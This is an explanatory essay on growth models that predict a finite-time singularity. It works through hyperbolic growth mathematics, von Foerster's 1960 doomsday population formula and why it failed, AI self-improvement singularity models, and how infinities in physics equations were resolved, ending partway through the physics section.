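# When a Growth Model Predicts Infinity: Real Singularity or Broken Assumption

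## How a growth model comes to predict infinity

A growth model is an equation that relates how fast something grows to other quantities, most often how much of it there already is. Demographers use such models for populations, economists for output, and AI researchers for the capability of AI systems. Most of these models give a finite value for every future date, but in some the quantity grows without limit as a specific date approaches. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the date is the singularity date, written t*. (Futurists use "singularity" more loosely, for almost any technological turning point.) A model can fit centuries of data closely and still have a singularity. Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) describes an example from 1960, which predicted that the human population would become infinite on that date.

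### Constant rates and rising rates

Money at a fixed rate of interest grows exponentially. It gains the same percentage every year, so it doubles in a fixed time. At 2% a year, the doubling time is about 34.65 years. A population of two growing at this rate reaches four after 34.65 years and eight after 69.3 years. It will eventually exceed any given number, but it is finite at every date.

Now let the percentage itself rise with the population. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, work through a simple case in which the growth rate doubles each time the population does:

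| Years elapsed | Population | Growth rate per year | Years to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 34.65 |
| 34.65 | 4 | 4% | 17.33 |
| 51.98 | 8 | 8% | 8.66 |
| 60.64 | 16 | 16% | 4.33 |
| 64.97 | 32 | 32% | 2.17 |
| 69.16 | 1,024 | 1,024% | 0.07 |

(The table omits four rows before the last.) Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, so the total time is 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) years. Each new term in the brackets closes half of the remaining gap between the running total and 2. The infinite sum is therefore exactly 2, and infinitely many doublings fit into 69.3 years.

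No real population could follow the table to its end. In the last row the doubling time is about 25 days, and five doublings later it is under a day. The rule allows this because it leaves out pregnancy, childhood and anything else that takes a minimum amount of time.

The early stages give little warning. When Sornette and Cauwels plot accelerating growth of this kind beside ordinary exponential growth, the accelerating curve rises more gently for most of its course and overtakes the exponential only near the end.

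Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains why a human population's growth rate might rise with its size. If two separate groups each grow at 2% a year and their members have no effect on one another, the two groups combined also grow at 2%. But people copy one another's inventions. A larger group has more inventors, and everybody in it can use each invention, so the combined group may grow faster than either group did alone. Crowding slows growth, and can cancel or reverse this effect. In a financial bubble, the feedback comes from imitation, as a rising price attracts buyers who push it up further. In AI, it comes from research, since AI systems that help build their successors may shorten the wait for the next improvement.

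### The equation dA/dt = kA^r

A single equation covers all of these cases:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the size of whatever is growing, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the pace, and the growth exponent r determines how strongly the gain depends on A. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). When r is 1, A drops out and the rate is constant. As A grows, the rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. For example, r = 0 gives linear growth, and r = 1/2 gives growth with the square of time.

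For r = 1 the solution is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693/k, or 34.65 years at a rate of 2%, as in the table.

For r = 2 the easiest route is to follow the reciprocal, 1/A, in place of A. If A gains kA² a year, then 1/A loses exactly k a year, whatever its current value. A quantity that falls at a steady pace reaches zero on a date that anyone can work out, and when 1/A reaches zero, A is infinite. Since 1/A starts at 1/A₀, the singularity date, counted from the start, is t* = 1/(kA₀), and the size before then is

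A = 1/(k(t* − t)).

With a population of two and a starting rate of 2%, k equals 0.01. The reciprocal of the population starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.01 a year, so it reaches zero after 50 years. The population reaches four after 25 years, eight after 37.5 and sixteen after 43.75, with each doubling taking half the remaining time. The table had 69.3 years rather than 50 because Sornette and Cauwels hold the rate constant during each doubling and then raise it in a jump, whereas in the equation it rises continuously. Both versions have a singularity, but this difference in how the feedback is written moves its date by about nineteen years.

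The same trick works for any r above 1, with A^(r−1) in place of A. The results, which Roodman gives in different letters, are

t* = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1))

A = [(r − 1)k(t* − t)]^(−1/(r−1)).

This is hyperbolic growth. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that the exponent need not be large. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, and the starting size then determines when it occurs. Sammis and Sornette, in *Positive Feedback, Memory and the Predictability of Earthquakes*, print the formula for this date with r − 1 in the numerator, which is correct only when r = 2.

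Putting the solution back into the percentage rate kA^(r−1) gives an expression from which both k and A have vanished:

growth rate = 1/((r − 1)(t* − t)).

The growth rate multiplied by the time left is therefore always 1/(r − 1). Someone who accepts the equation and knows today's growth rate needs only r to get the date. If the rate is now 2% a year, the singularity is 25 years away for r = 3, 50 years for r = 2, 100 years for r = 1.5 and 500 years for r = 1.1. A small error in r shifts the date by centuries when r is close to 1.

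### A straight line that never arrives

Hyperbolic growth has a visual signature. In the solution above, cutting the time left to a tenth always multiplies A by the same factor, no matter when one does it. On a logarithmic scale equal factors take up equal distances: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. So if the vertical axis shows the logarithm of A and the horizontal axis the logarithm of the time left until t*, the points fall on a straight line. In symbols,

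log A = constant − (1/(r − 1)) × log(t* − t).

The steepness of the line gives r. On a different plot, with a logarithmic vertical axis and ordinary calendar time along the bottom, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upward.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) plots gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, on three sets of axes. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. On ordinary axes it looks like a hockey stick. With a logarithmic vertical axis it is still far from straight. When he also spaces the horizontal axis by the logarithm of the years left until 2047, the median singularity date in his statistical model, a straight line fits very well, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it.

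If the line is extended forward, output is $500 trillion ten years before 2047, $30.7 quadrillion one year before, and $1.9 quintillion about a tenth of a year before. Each tenfold cut in the time left multiplies output about sixtyfold, which corresponds to an r of roughly 1.56. The predicted infinity is this growth continuing without limit as 2047 approaches. The line never reaches 2047 itself, because a logarithmic axis has no zero, and after 0.1 years left come 0.01 and 0.001, each the same distance further along.

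You have to choose t* before you can draw the plot's horizontal axis. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population with t* set to 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three lines captured the acceleration, with later dates fitting the recent data better and the early data worse. A fairly straight line is therefore evidence that growth was hyperbolic over the period plotted, but much weaker evidence for the particular date.

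### Very large and infinite

The economist Robert Solow, whom Roodman quotes, joked about the difference between a quantity that will eventually exceed any bound and one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Exponential growth is of the first kind, and so is some much faster growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern holds, after ten years the quantity is growing by 1,200% a month. This growth is superexponential because the percentage rate keeps rising, but the quantity is still finite on every date.

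In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity, because every r above 1 produces one. Other equations allow the growth rate to keep rising without a singularity, so a rising growth rate alone does not establish that one lies ahead. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call it a "Type I" growth explosion when the growth rate rises without bound over time, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time.

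A toy economy of Roodman's shows how little can separate finite growth from infinite growth. It starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and it produces one unit of output. In every generation each of the four stocks grows by the amount of the output. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4 in the first generation. The same rule then gives 36, 1,764 and more than three million. These numbers grow very quickly, but each is finite. If investment happens continuously instead of once a generation, the stocks obey the equation with r = 2 and with k and the starting size both equal to 1, which makes t* exactly one generation. Output in the continuous version therefore becomes infinite at the moment when output in the stepwise version reaches 4.

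Roodman concludes that real innovations take time to spread, and that these lags rule out infinity but still allow stupendous growth. That seems right. A very large forecast may be correct, but a forecast of infinitely many people or dollars cannot be, so it is useful to find out what produced the infinity.

### What the infinity can mean

A predicted infinity may reflect a real abrupt event. In an example from Sornette and Cauwels, the neck of a drop hanging from a tap comes under more stress as it thins, which makes it thin faster. The singularity in the mathematics corresponds to the moment the neck breaks and the drop falls. An infinity may also come from an assumption that holds over the range of the data but fails beyond it, or it may result only from the choice of measure. If a machine makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, its average time between failures goes to infinity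 while its success rate reaches 100%. More than one of these explanations can apply, and an infinity in one measure may well accompany a real change in the thing measured.

Deciding that an assumption has failed takes some care. For example, *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) starts from a model in which the growth rate per head is proportional to exp(Ky), where y is the size of the population and K measures the feedback from size to growth. When Ky is small, exp(Ky) is nearly the same as 1 + Ky. If K is positive, substituting 1 + Ky gives a hyperbola near t*, the same curve as in the 1960 population forecast. But y grows without limit as t* approaches, so Ky cannot stay small, and the substitution fails where the model predicts infinity.

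For positive K, the full model also becomes infinite, and sooner than the simplified one, because exp(Ky) is larger than 1 + Ky. The substitution therefore did not cause the infinity. Changing the sign of K removes the singularity. When Zaccone and colleagues fit the model to United Nations projections for 2025 to 2050, they found a negative K, which means that the larger the population, the more slowly it grows.

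Models of hyperinflation can predict a real change while relying on a false assumption. In some of them, people expect prices to rise faster because prices have been rising faster, and this feedback leads to a singularity at a finite time, t*. *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes* (2008) points out that governments and central banks have to act before t*. The models' unstated assumption that nobody will intervene is therefore false. The hyperinflation still ends somewhat before t*, because the approaching singularity forces governments and central banks to intervene.

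Hardly anyone who works with these models expects a literal infinity. Johansen and Sornette call an infinite population "clearly impossible on a finite Earth", and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anybody in its field believes AI capability will become infinite. They disagree about what the predicted infinity means. Johansen and Sornette interpret it as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and think the date is worth estimating. Roodman treats it as a symptom of instability, which could produce a collapse as easily as a boom. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says a hyperbola can be a successful model if it fits a wide range of capabilities better than an exponential does, even though something will probably stop the real process before t*.

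## Past forecasts that ran to infinity, and what happened

The best-known forecast of infinity is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

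Observers could have seen that the formula was failing before 2026, the year it predicted an infinite population. Its predictions held up well for about thirty years after publication, but one of two statistics showed the failure roughly twenty years before the other.

### People as a single player

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors defined a population's productivity as its birth rate minus its death rate. If productivity is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists more often assume that productivity falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. If each added individual lowers it by the same amount, the population follows the S-shaped logistic curve and levels off at a fixed size. Fruit flies in milk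 bottles and bacteria in petri dishes grow roughly this way.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be an exception. Creatures that cannot communicate compete, mostly gaining at each other's expense, but people can form coalitions. Taken far enough, this makes the whole population a single player in a two-person game against nature. A larger population might be a stronger player, better at removing hazards and improving living conditions, so its productivity would rise with its numbers. As evidence, they cited the long build-up of human societies, the growth of cities and the recent spread of mass communication. They made the argument in only a few paragraphs and offered its conclusion as a hypothesis to check against data.

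In symbols, the hypothesis is

growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

where N is the number of people and a₀ is a constant. This is the equation dA/dt = kA^r from the previous section in other letters. (Their k is an exponent, and r equals 1 + 1/k.) Because 1/k is positive, r is above 1 for any finite k, so the model had a singularity before anyone fitted it to anything. Data from a population growing almost exponentially would have given a very large k and a remote date, but there would still have been a date.

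They introduced the dependence on N as a weak one, but in the 1960 fit the exponent 1/k was about 1.01, which means that doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate. Smith and Moore, in a classroom exercise on the same model, ask students to check whether the exponent is small.

### The fit and the joke

The data were 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The team left out estimates that seemed merely to copy others. They then used least squares, the standard method of making a curve's squared errors as small as possible, to fit

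N = K/(t* − t)^k

and obtained

- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009.

The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is good for a series that reaches back to antiquity. Because k is so close to 1, the population is nearly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, and the doubling time is about half the years left. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its own general formula gives 0.50.) By this formula, the population should have been doubling about every 33 years in 1960, every five and a half years in 2016, and in under six months by the end of 2025.

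The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November, but the fit could not be used to identify a particular Friday, because one hundredth of a year is nearly four days and the stated margin is five and a half years either way. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date was a joke.

In another of the paper's jokes, the team calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while an observer in 1960 could do it to within about 10. These shrinking margins only measure how precisely the data fix the date if the population stays on the hyperbola. They would have kept narrowing whether or not people were about to change how many children they had.

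Running the formula backward gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it also gives a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper explains that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning that far back, which puts a limit on how far into the past the equation is valid.

### A thermostat for people

The paper agreed with the optimists of its day about food. It argued that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, so famine would not stop the growth. Instead, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death." Under the formula, this squeezing would come very close to the singularity. Using the paper's figure of 52.7 million square miles for the earth's land area, each person would still have about 24 square feet one day before the singularity and about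 one square foot an hour before.

The paper then proposed that people, who were shaping more and more of their own environment, could limit their numbers before some outside force did. Von Foerster and his coauthors called the mechanism a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. It would hold the population constant, at a level they thought was of secondary importance. Births would have to match deaths, and as nobody wanted shorter lives, the control had to work on births. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to an average family of slightly more than two children. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They also mentioned space travel, but regretted that the travelers could not be allowed back. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, which ended by noting that von Foerster had three children, reported all these proposals as serious.

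### Thirty good years

The table compares the formula's results with actual population figures. The years in which the population reached three, four, five and seven billion come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021). The other actual figures are rounded standard estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −12% |
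| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | −7% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 | +66% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | +241% |

For three decades, the formula erred only by underestimating world population. The cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby's bibliography, in *Papers on World Population*, includes James Serrin's 1975 note in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby's own 1987 note, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was ahead by about 7%. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates the formula's first loss of accuracy to about 1993.

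Even the overshoot in 2000 did not conclusively refute the formula. With t* moved to the late end of its stated margin, 2032.37, and K and k unchanged, the formula gives 5.7 billion for 2000, which is below the actual figure. A defender could have argued that doomsday would still come, a few years later than predicted. That defense had failed by 2020, because even the later date implies nearly 15 billion people for that year.

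### The growth rate failed first

A hyperbola also predicts the growth rate, and that prediction has a very different record. The next table compares average growth rates between the milestones.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–1960 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987–2011 | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 2011–2020 | 1.2% | 9.2% |

The actual growth rate peaked in the late 1960s at roughly 2.1% and then fell. The formula's rate kept rising, overtook the actual rate in the mid-1970s, and by 1980 was higher than any the world population had ever reached. From then on, the population could have returned to the curve only if the trend in births and deaths had reversed.

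Population took longer to fall behind the formula than the growth rate did, because it had grown faster than the formula for more than a decade after 1960. By 1974 it was about 14% ahead, and slower growth took about twenty years to erase that lead. Umpleby's 1987 title was therefore correct about the number of people, although the growth rate the formula required was already well above the actual one. Moving the date doesn't correct the growth rate. With t* at 2032.37, the formula still requires 3.1% growth in 2000, more than double the actual rate.

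Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an essay on the end of hyperbolic growth, says that the equations stopped holding in 1961, which is too early. The population grew faster than the formula predicted for more than a decade after 1960, including a few years after the growth rate peaked. Better dates for the break are the mid-1970s for the growth rate and the mid-1990s for the population level.

At the time, it would have been harder to be sure that growth had fallen below the formula's prediction. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, Keyfitz (1977) calculated that the population, then passing four billion, would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at the current rate. This implies growth of about 1.8% a year, when the formula predicted 2.0%. A bad decade or an error in the census returns could have caused a gap of that size. Ten years later the formula predicted 2.5%, and the gap was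 too wide for either explanation.

Anyone tracking a hyperbolic forecast should therefore plot the growth rate as well as the quantity. The quantity includes all past growth, so it can stay close to the forecast even after growth has fallen short. The rate reflects only current growth, and the hyperbola predicts a specific rate for every year.

### Smaller families

The failed assumption was that a larger population, with better technology and living conditions, would have a larger surplus of births over deaths. Living conditions improved, and as DeGeurin remarks, human ingenuity kept the world mostly fed. But people with better lives chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

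The birth rate has halved, as the peoplo-stat was supposed to make it do. No worldwide control mechanism caused this, although some governments did press their citizens hard to have fewer children. The decline has not yet stopped population growth, partly because death rates fell too. Von Foerster and his coauthors had foreseen this difficulty when they warned that the gap between births and deaths was widening. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. This is true of the equation, in which a larger N can only raise the growth rate, but it is less fair to the paper, which ends by urging people to make that choice.

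Slate Star Codex points out a second assumption that would have failed eventually, because human beings can multiply only so fast, however much food and technology they have. The essay sets the limit at one doubling per generation, which seems too strict, since couples who raise six children to adulthood triple the population in a generation. With 25-year generations, doubling means growth of 2.8% a year, a rate the formula passed in 1991, and tripling means 4.4%, which it passed in 2004. Under either limit, the formula would have broken down around the turn of the century even if nobody had wanted a smaller family. Growth actually began to slow in the late 1960s, well before this limit could have taken effect.

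Researchers still dispute why people wanted smaller families. The usual explanation is the demographic transition, the shift from many births and deaths to few of both as countries grow richer. Bradshaw (2026) replies to a critic of an earlier paper that took the slowdown after 1960 as evidence that humanity had exceeded its carrying capacity, the number of people the environment can support. Bradshaw argues that demographic transition theory mainly describes what happened and does not require the growth rate to fall. If the carrying-capacity explanation is right, crowding did slow growth, and von Foerster's mistake was to set the logistic curve aside. If families got smaller because parents had other plans for their time and money, the logistic curve would also have been wrong, or right for the wrong reason. The growth rate fell in either case, so the population totals in the tables cannot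 show which explanation is correct. They do show that the feedback from population size to growth was no longer positive, as it had been for centuries. Zaccone and colleagues found that this feedback was negative in projections up to 2050.

### Was it a forecast at all?

As the date approached, several writers asked whether it was fair to call the paper wrong. Javier Birchenall reassessed it in *Science* in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credited the paper with innovative modeling and described both its early success and its ultimate failure. Rocha objects that this treats a tongue-in-cheek argument as a prediction. He thinks von Foerster wanted to show that projecting the past forward is hopeless when the system can adapt, and that people should curb population growth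 before the planet's limits did.

Rocha's account deserves weight because he discussed the paper with von Foerster in person. But he was also a protégé whose graduate applications von Foerster supported, and he is recalling conversations from decades ago. The 1960 paper supports his account only in part. Its subtitle predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years, and the paper's proposed peoplo-stat would be pointless if doomsday were certain. But the paper never argues that extrapolation fails for systems that regulate themselves. It says "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and it expresses considerable confidence that technology will keep pace.

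MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's papers for evidence of what he intended. The papers show that he worked on the comedy. In an early version humanity would "choke" to death, which he and his coauthors later changed to being squeezed. He had trained as a magician in Vienna, and he never publicly admitted to a trick. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he mistook it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke. But he also answered a woman in Nova Scotia who wrote to him about unwanted pregnancies and unsafe birth control, and he promised to use what influence he had on her behalf. MacEachern does not claim that this evidence settles the question, but it suggests that von Foerster was serious about birth rates and playful about the date, which is also how Time understood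 him in 1960.

So the charge that he expected infinitely many people is mistaken, but this defends the formula less than Rocha seems to think. It is still true that a population growing along that curve would have become infinite in 2026, even though the real population left the curve. But predicting the population in 2026 requires knowing whether it will stay on the curve, and a good fit to two thousand years of data turned out to be a poor guide to that. "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", a 1962 reply to critics, returned to this distinction between a conditional projection and a forecast. Others went on using the formula as a forecast for another quarter of a century.

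### The same loop with machines in it

Slate Star Codex attributes the past acceleration of the world economy to a feedback loop in which more people meant more inventions, inventions meant more food and wealth, and wealth meant more people. On this account, the loop broke when richer parents stopped having more children, so population growth slowed and the economy stopped accelerating at around the same time. The essay adds that AI might restore the loop. A society cannot easily turn money into human researchers, but it could buy more computers, and if these did research, growth could again speed up as the economy got larger.

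Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, cites a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, as a simple early example of a model with a singularity. Solomonoff modeled the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI systems. Its growth depended on annual spending on AI and on computing power per dollar, which itself grew exponentially. In 1999, the roboticist Hans Moravec built another simple model with a singularity, and according to Kendiukhov, he thought the assumptions behind the infinity were too optimistic.

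Neither can be scored the way the population forecast can. Solomonoff's loop requires AI systems that add substantially to the research workforce, and for most of the four decades since 1985 there were none. The lack of a singularity over those years, despite enormous growth in computing power per dollar, is weak evidence against his model because the feedback loop that produces the singularity was barely operating.

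Kendiukhov's own model uses processor performance as a rough measure of AI and assumes that the human brain is 100 times as powerful as the best computers of the time. While human engineers design the machines, performance doubles every 18 months, so the machines catch up after about ten years. They then take over the design work, and each gain in performance makes them proportionally faster at achieving the next. Growth changes from exponential to hyperbolic, following the equation with r = 2, and the singularity comes 2.16 years later. That is about twelve years from the starting point, or roughly 2032 counting from the paper's publication.

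The predicted date, which has not yet arrived, depends little on the guess about the brain. If the gap between brains and computers is ten times wider than assumed, the singularity comes only about five years later, because exponential growth covers a factor of ten in that time. The other assumptions matter far more. Kendiukhov shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of machine intelligence, AI grows faster than exponentially forever but never reaches infinity. The equation also leaves out the time needed to build and test a new processor. Kendiukhov offers the calculation as an illustration and says that physical limits rule out a literal infinity.

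### Why these cases give no base rate

We can know without a track record that forecasts of infinity always fail in the literal sense. A track record would be more useful for showing how often something dramatic happens near the predicted date, but we have almost no data on that. Of the forecasts above, only the one from 1960 had a calendar date that has now passed. Its failure is weak evidence, because a method that worked half the time would still fail its first trial half the time.

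More similar cases would not help much unless someone collected them systematically. People still write about the 1960 paper because it had a startling title, a precise date and a good joke. Nobody keeps a list of all the growth models that researchers have fitted with an exponent above 1, and most of those that went wrong without a memorable date have probably been forgotten. The cases are also not independent, because if slower population growth also slowed the world economy, the failed forecasts of infinite population and infinite output are largely the same failure counted twice.

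Shendruk compiled a much larger set of about 280 dated doomsday predictions going back to the first century, and admits that it is incomplete. In most of them, God destroys the world. The predictions share a subject with the 1960 paper but not a method, so they are a poor guide to how fitted curves behave. The list also had to consist entirely of failures, since a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it.

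Even a complete list would need a rule for what counts as a success. Human population growth began to change course about sixty years before t*, and the change was sharp by historical standards. Johansen and Sornette interpret a singularity as a sign of a coming change of regime. The 1960 forecast succeeded on a generous version of their view, but failed on a stricter version that requires the change to come close to t*.

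## What infinities have turned out to mean in physics

Physics has a better record to learn from than forecasting does. Physicists say a quantity diverges when it grows past every finite value, and they have found out what most of the divergences in their equations meant. Some came from using an approximation where it was no longer accurate, some came from a bad choice of coordinates, and some marked an event that really is abrupt. A few remain unexplained. Many are not finite-time singularities, because the quantity diverges as a speed or a temperature, rather than time, nears a critical value.

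### Approximations that fail

In the 1920s, Ludwig Prandtl and Hermann Glauert found a simple rule for the air pressure on a wing. Calculate how far the pressure would differ from that of the surrounding air if air could not be compressed, then multiply by

1/√(1 − M²)

where M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The factor is 1.15 at Mach 0.5, 1.67 at Mach 0.8, 7.1 at Mach 0.99 and infinite at Mach 1.

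Prandtl and Glauert's rule predicts infinite pressure at Mach 1 because they assumed that a thin wing disturbs the air only slightly, and dropped every term that multiplies one small disturbance by another. One of the terms they kept contains the factor 1 − M², where M is the Mach number. Near Mach 1 that term approaches zero, so the dropped terms are no longer small compared with it. Restoring the largest of them makes the pressure finite and gives a rough estimate of where the rule fails. For a wing whose thickness is 6% of its width from front to back, the estimate is about Mach 0.92, where the rule multiplies the low-speed pressure change by only about 2.5. In practice the rule works well up to about Mach 0.7.

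Shock waves do form near the speed of sound, and the drag coefficient (drag adjusted for speed and air density) can rise to more than ten times its low-speed value. It peaks around Mach 1 and falls again above about Mach 1.2. Some people took the steep rise for an impenetrable "sound barrier", although rifle bullets had been flying faster than sound since the nineteenth century. The Bell X-1 aircraft flew faster than sound in level flight in 1947.

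The Rayleigh-Jeans law, which describes the radiation inside a hot oven, failed for a deeper reason. In classical physics, every way in which the radiation can vibrate has the same average energy, k_BT, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. There are more possible vibrations at higher frequencies, without limit, so the total energy is infinite even in a lukewarm oven. Max Planck's formula of 1900 replaces k_BT with

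hν/(e^(hν/k_BT) − 1)

where ν is the frequency and h is Planck's constant. When hν is a tenth of k_BT, this gives 95% of the classical energy. When the two are equal it gives 58%, and when hν is ten times k_BT it gives less than 0.05%. The high frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total is finite.

Planck's constant supplies the cut-off here, meaning the neglected effect that takes over before a quantity becomes infinite. Nobody could have found this cut-off by studying the classical equations, because the constant does not appear in them. Planck was trying to explain new measurements, not remove an infinity. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had just measured radiation at long infrared wavelengths and found that the formula then in use, which worked at short wavelengths, failed there. Planck found a formula that fitted both ranges and worked out a justification for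 it over the next two months. Paul Ehrenfest did not name the classical infinity the "ultraviolet catastrophe" until 1911.

The 1960 population formula is more like the Rayleigh-Jeans law than the Prandtl-Glauert rule, because nothing in the formula could have shown when smaller families would end the acceleration.

### When the equation and the fluid disagree

In *Singularities in Fluid Mechanics*, Moffatt (2019) separates singularities that disappear when the geometry is described more accurately from those that require additional physics. Slow flow near a sharp corner is an example of the first kind. If the corner is narrower than about 147 degrees, the equations give an infinite series of eddies, each smaller and weaker than the last. No real corner is perfectly sharp, and rounding it even slightly makes the number of eddies finite. The eddies are real, and a 1979 photograph shows the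 two largest.

His example of the physical kind has no infinity in it at all. Two cylinders turning in opposite directions under the surface of golden syrup pull the surface down into a crease. An exact solution gives the radius of the crease's tip as

R/d = (256/3) × e^(−32πC)

where d is the depth of the cylinders and C measures the strength of viscosity relative to surface tension. With C equal to 1, the radius is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴² of the depth. For cylinders one centimeter down, the formula already gives a tip as small as an atom when C is about 0.23, and beyond that it describes nothing that could exist. The missing physics is the air above the syrup. Pressure builds up in the crease until air breaks through as bubbles.

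So a finite answer can be as wrong as an infinite one. Roodman's extrapolated output of $1.9 quintillion, about a tenth of a year before his singularity, is finite but no more believable than the infinity that follows.

Mathematicians recently settled a much harder question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of viscous fluids such as air and water. After about 90 years of uncertainty, they now know that a smooth flow obeying these equations in three dimensions can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system, which ran as a group of 10,000 agents according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). This proof left open the case in which no outside force pushes the fluid, as Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Helped Claim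 the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that case in November, also with heavy use of AI. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines how the November proof works. Alpöge and Buckmaster first built an approximate solution numerically, in which the same pattern of flow keeps recurring, smaller and faster each time. They then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Infinitely many repetitions fit into a finite time, just as infinitely many doublings fitted into 69.3 years in Sornette and Cauwels's table. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes an earlier method for simpler fluid equations, which adds finer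 and finer ripples to a flow as the singularity approaches. The ripples can be large while the changes to the outside force stay tiny, so the flow becomes singular under a force that remains smooth.

The proofs do not mean that water can reach infinite speed, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous, which makes sense only at scales much larger than a molecule. *Physical completion of the Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), written before the proofs, argues that a singularity would be a property of the idealization, because the equations leave out the random motion of molecules and allow infinitely fine detail. Engineers reacted similarly. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that the equations have "a certain regime of validity", and Kovac describes the flow in OpenAI's proof as so contrived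 that it is unlikely to matter for any real system.

An equation can also stay finite in conditions where its assumptions no longer hold well enough to use it. Moffatt and Kimura (2019), in *Towards a finite-time singularity of the Navier-Stokes equations. Part 2*, model two vortex rings, like smoke rings, that collide at an angle. In one run, the core of each vortex shrinks to less than two trillionths of the ring's original radius and then widens again. For a ring one meter in radius, that is much smaller than an atom. Their model ignores some effects that might slow the process, including changes in the shape of the cores. But if it is roughly right, whether the core ever reaches exactly zero is, as they put it, "to some extent academic".

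### Coordinates that fail

On a Mercator map, the North Pole is infinitely far up the page. An explorer can still walk to it, because the infinity comes from the map's projection.

Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution of Einstein's equations, which describes the space around a spherical mass, has an infinity of this kind. One term in its formula for distances contains the factor 1/(1 − r_s/r), which is infinite at r = r_s. Here r is the distance from the center (defined through the area of a sphere around it), and r_s is the Schwarzschild radius, about 3 km for the mass of the sun. A falling object takes infinitely long to reach r_s as measured by the formula's time coordinate, which matches the clocks of distant observers.

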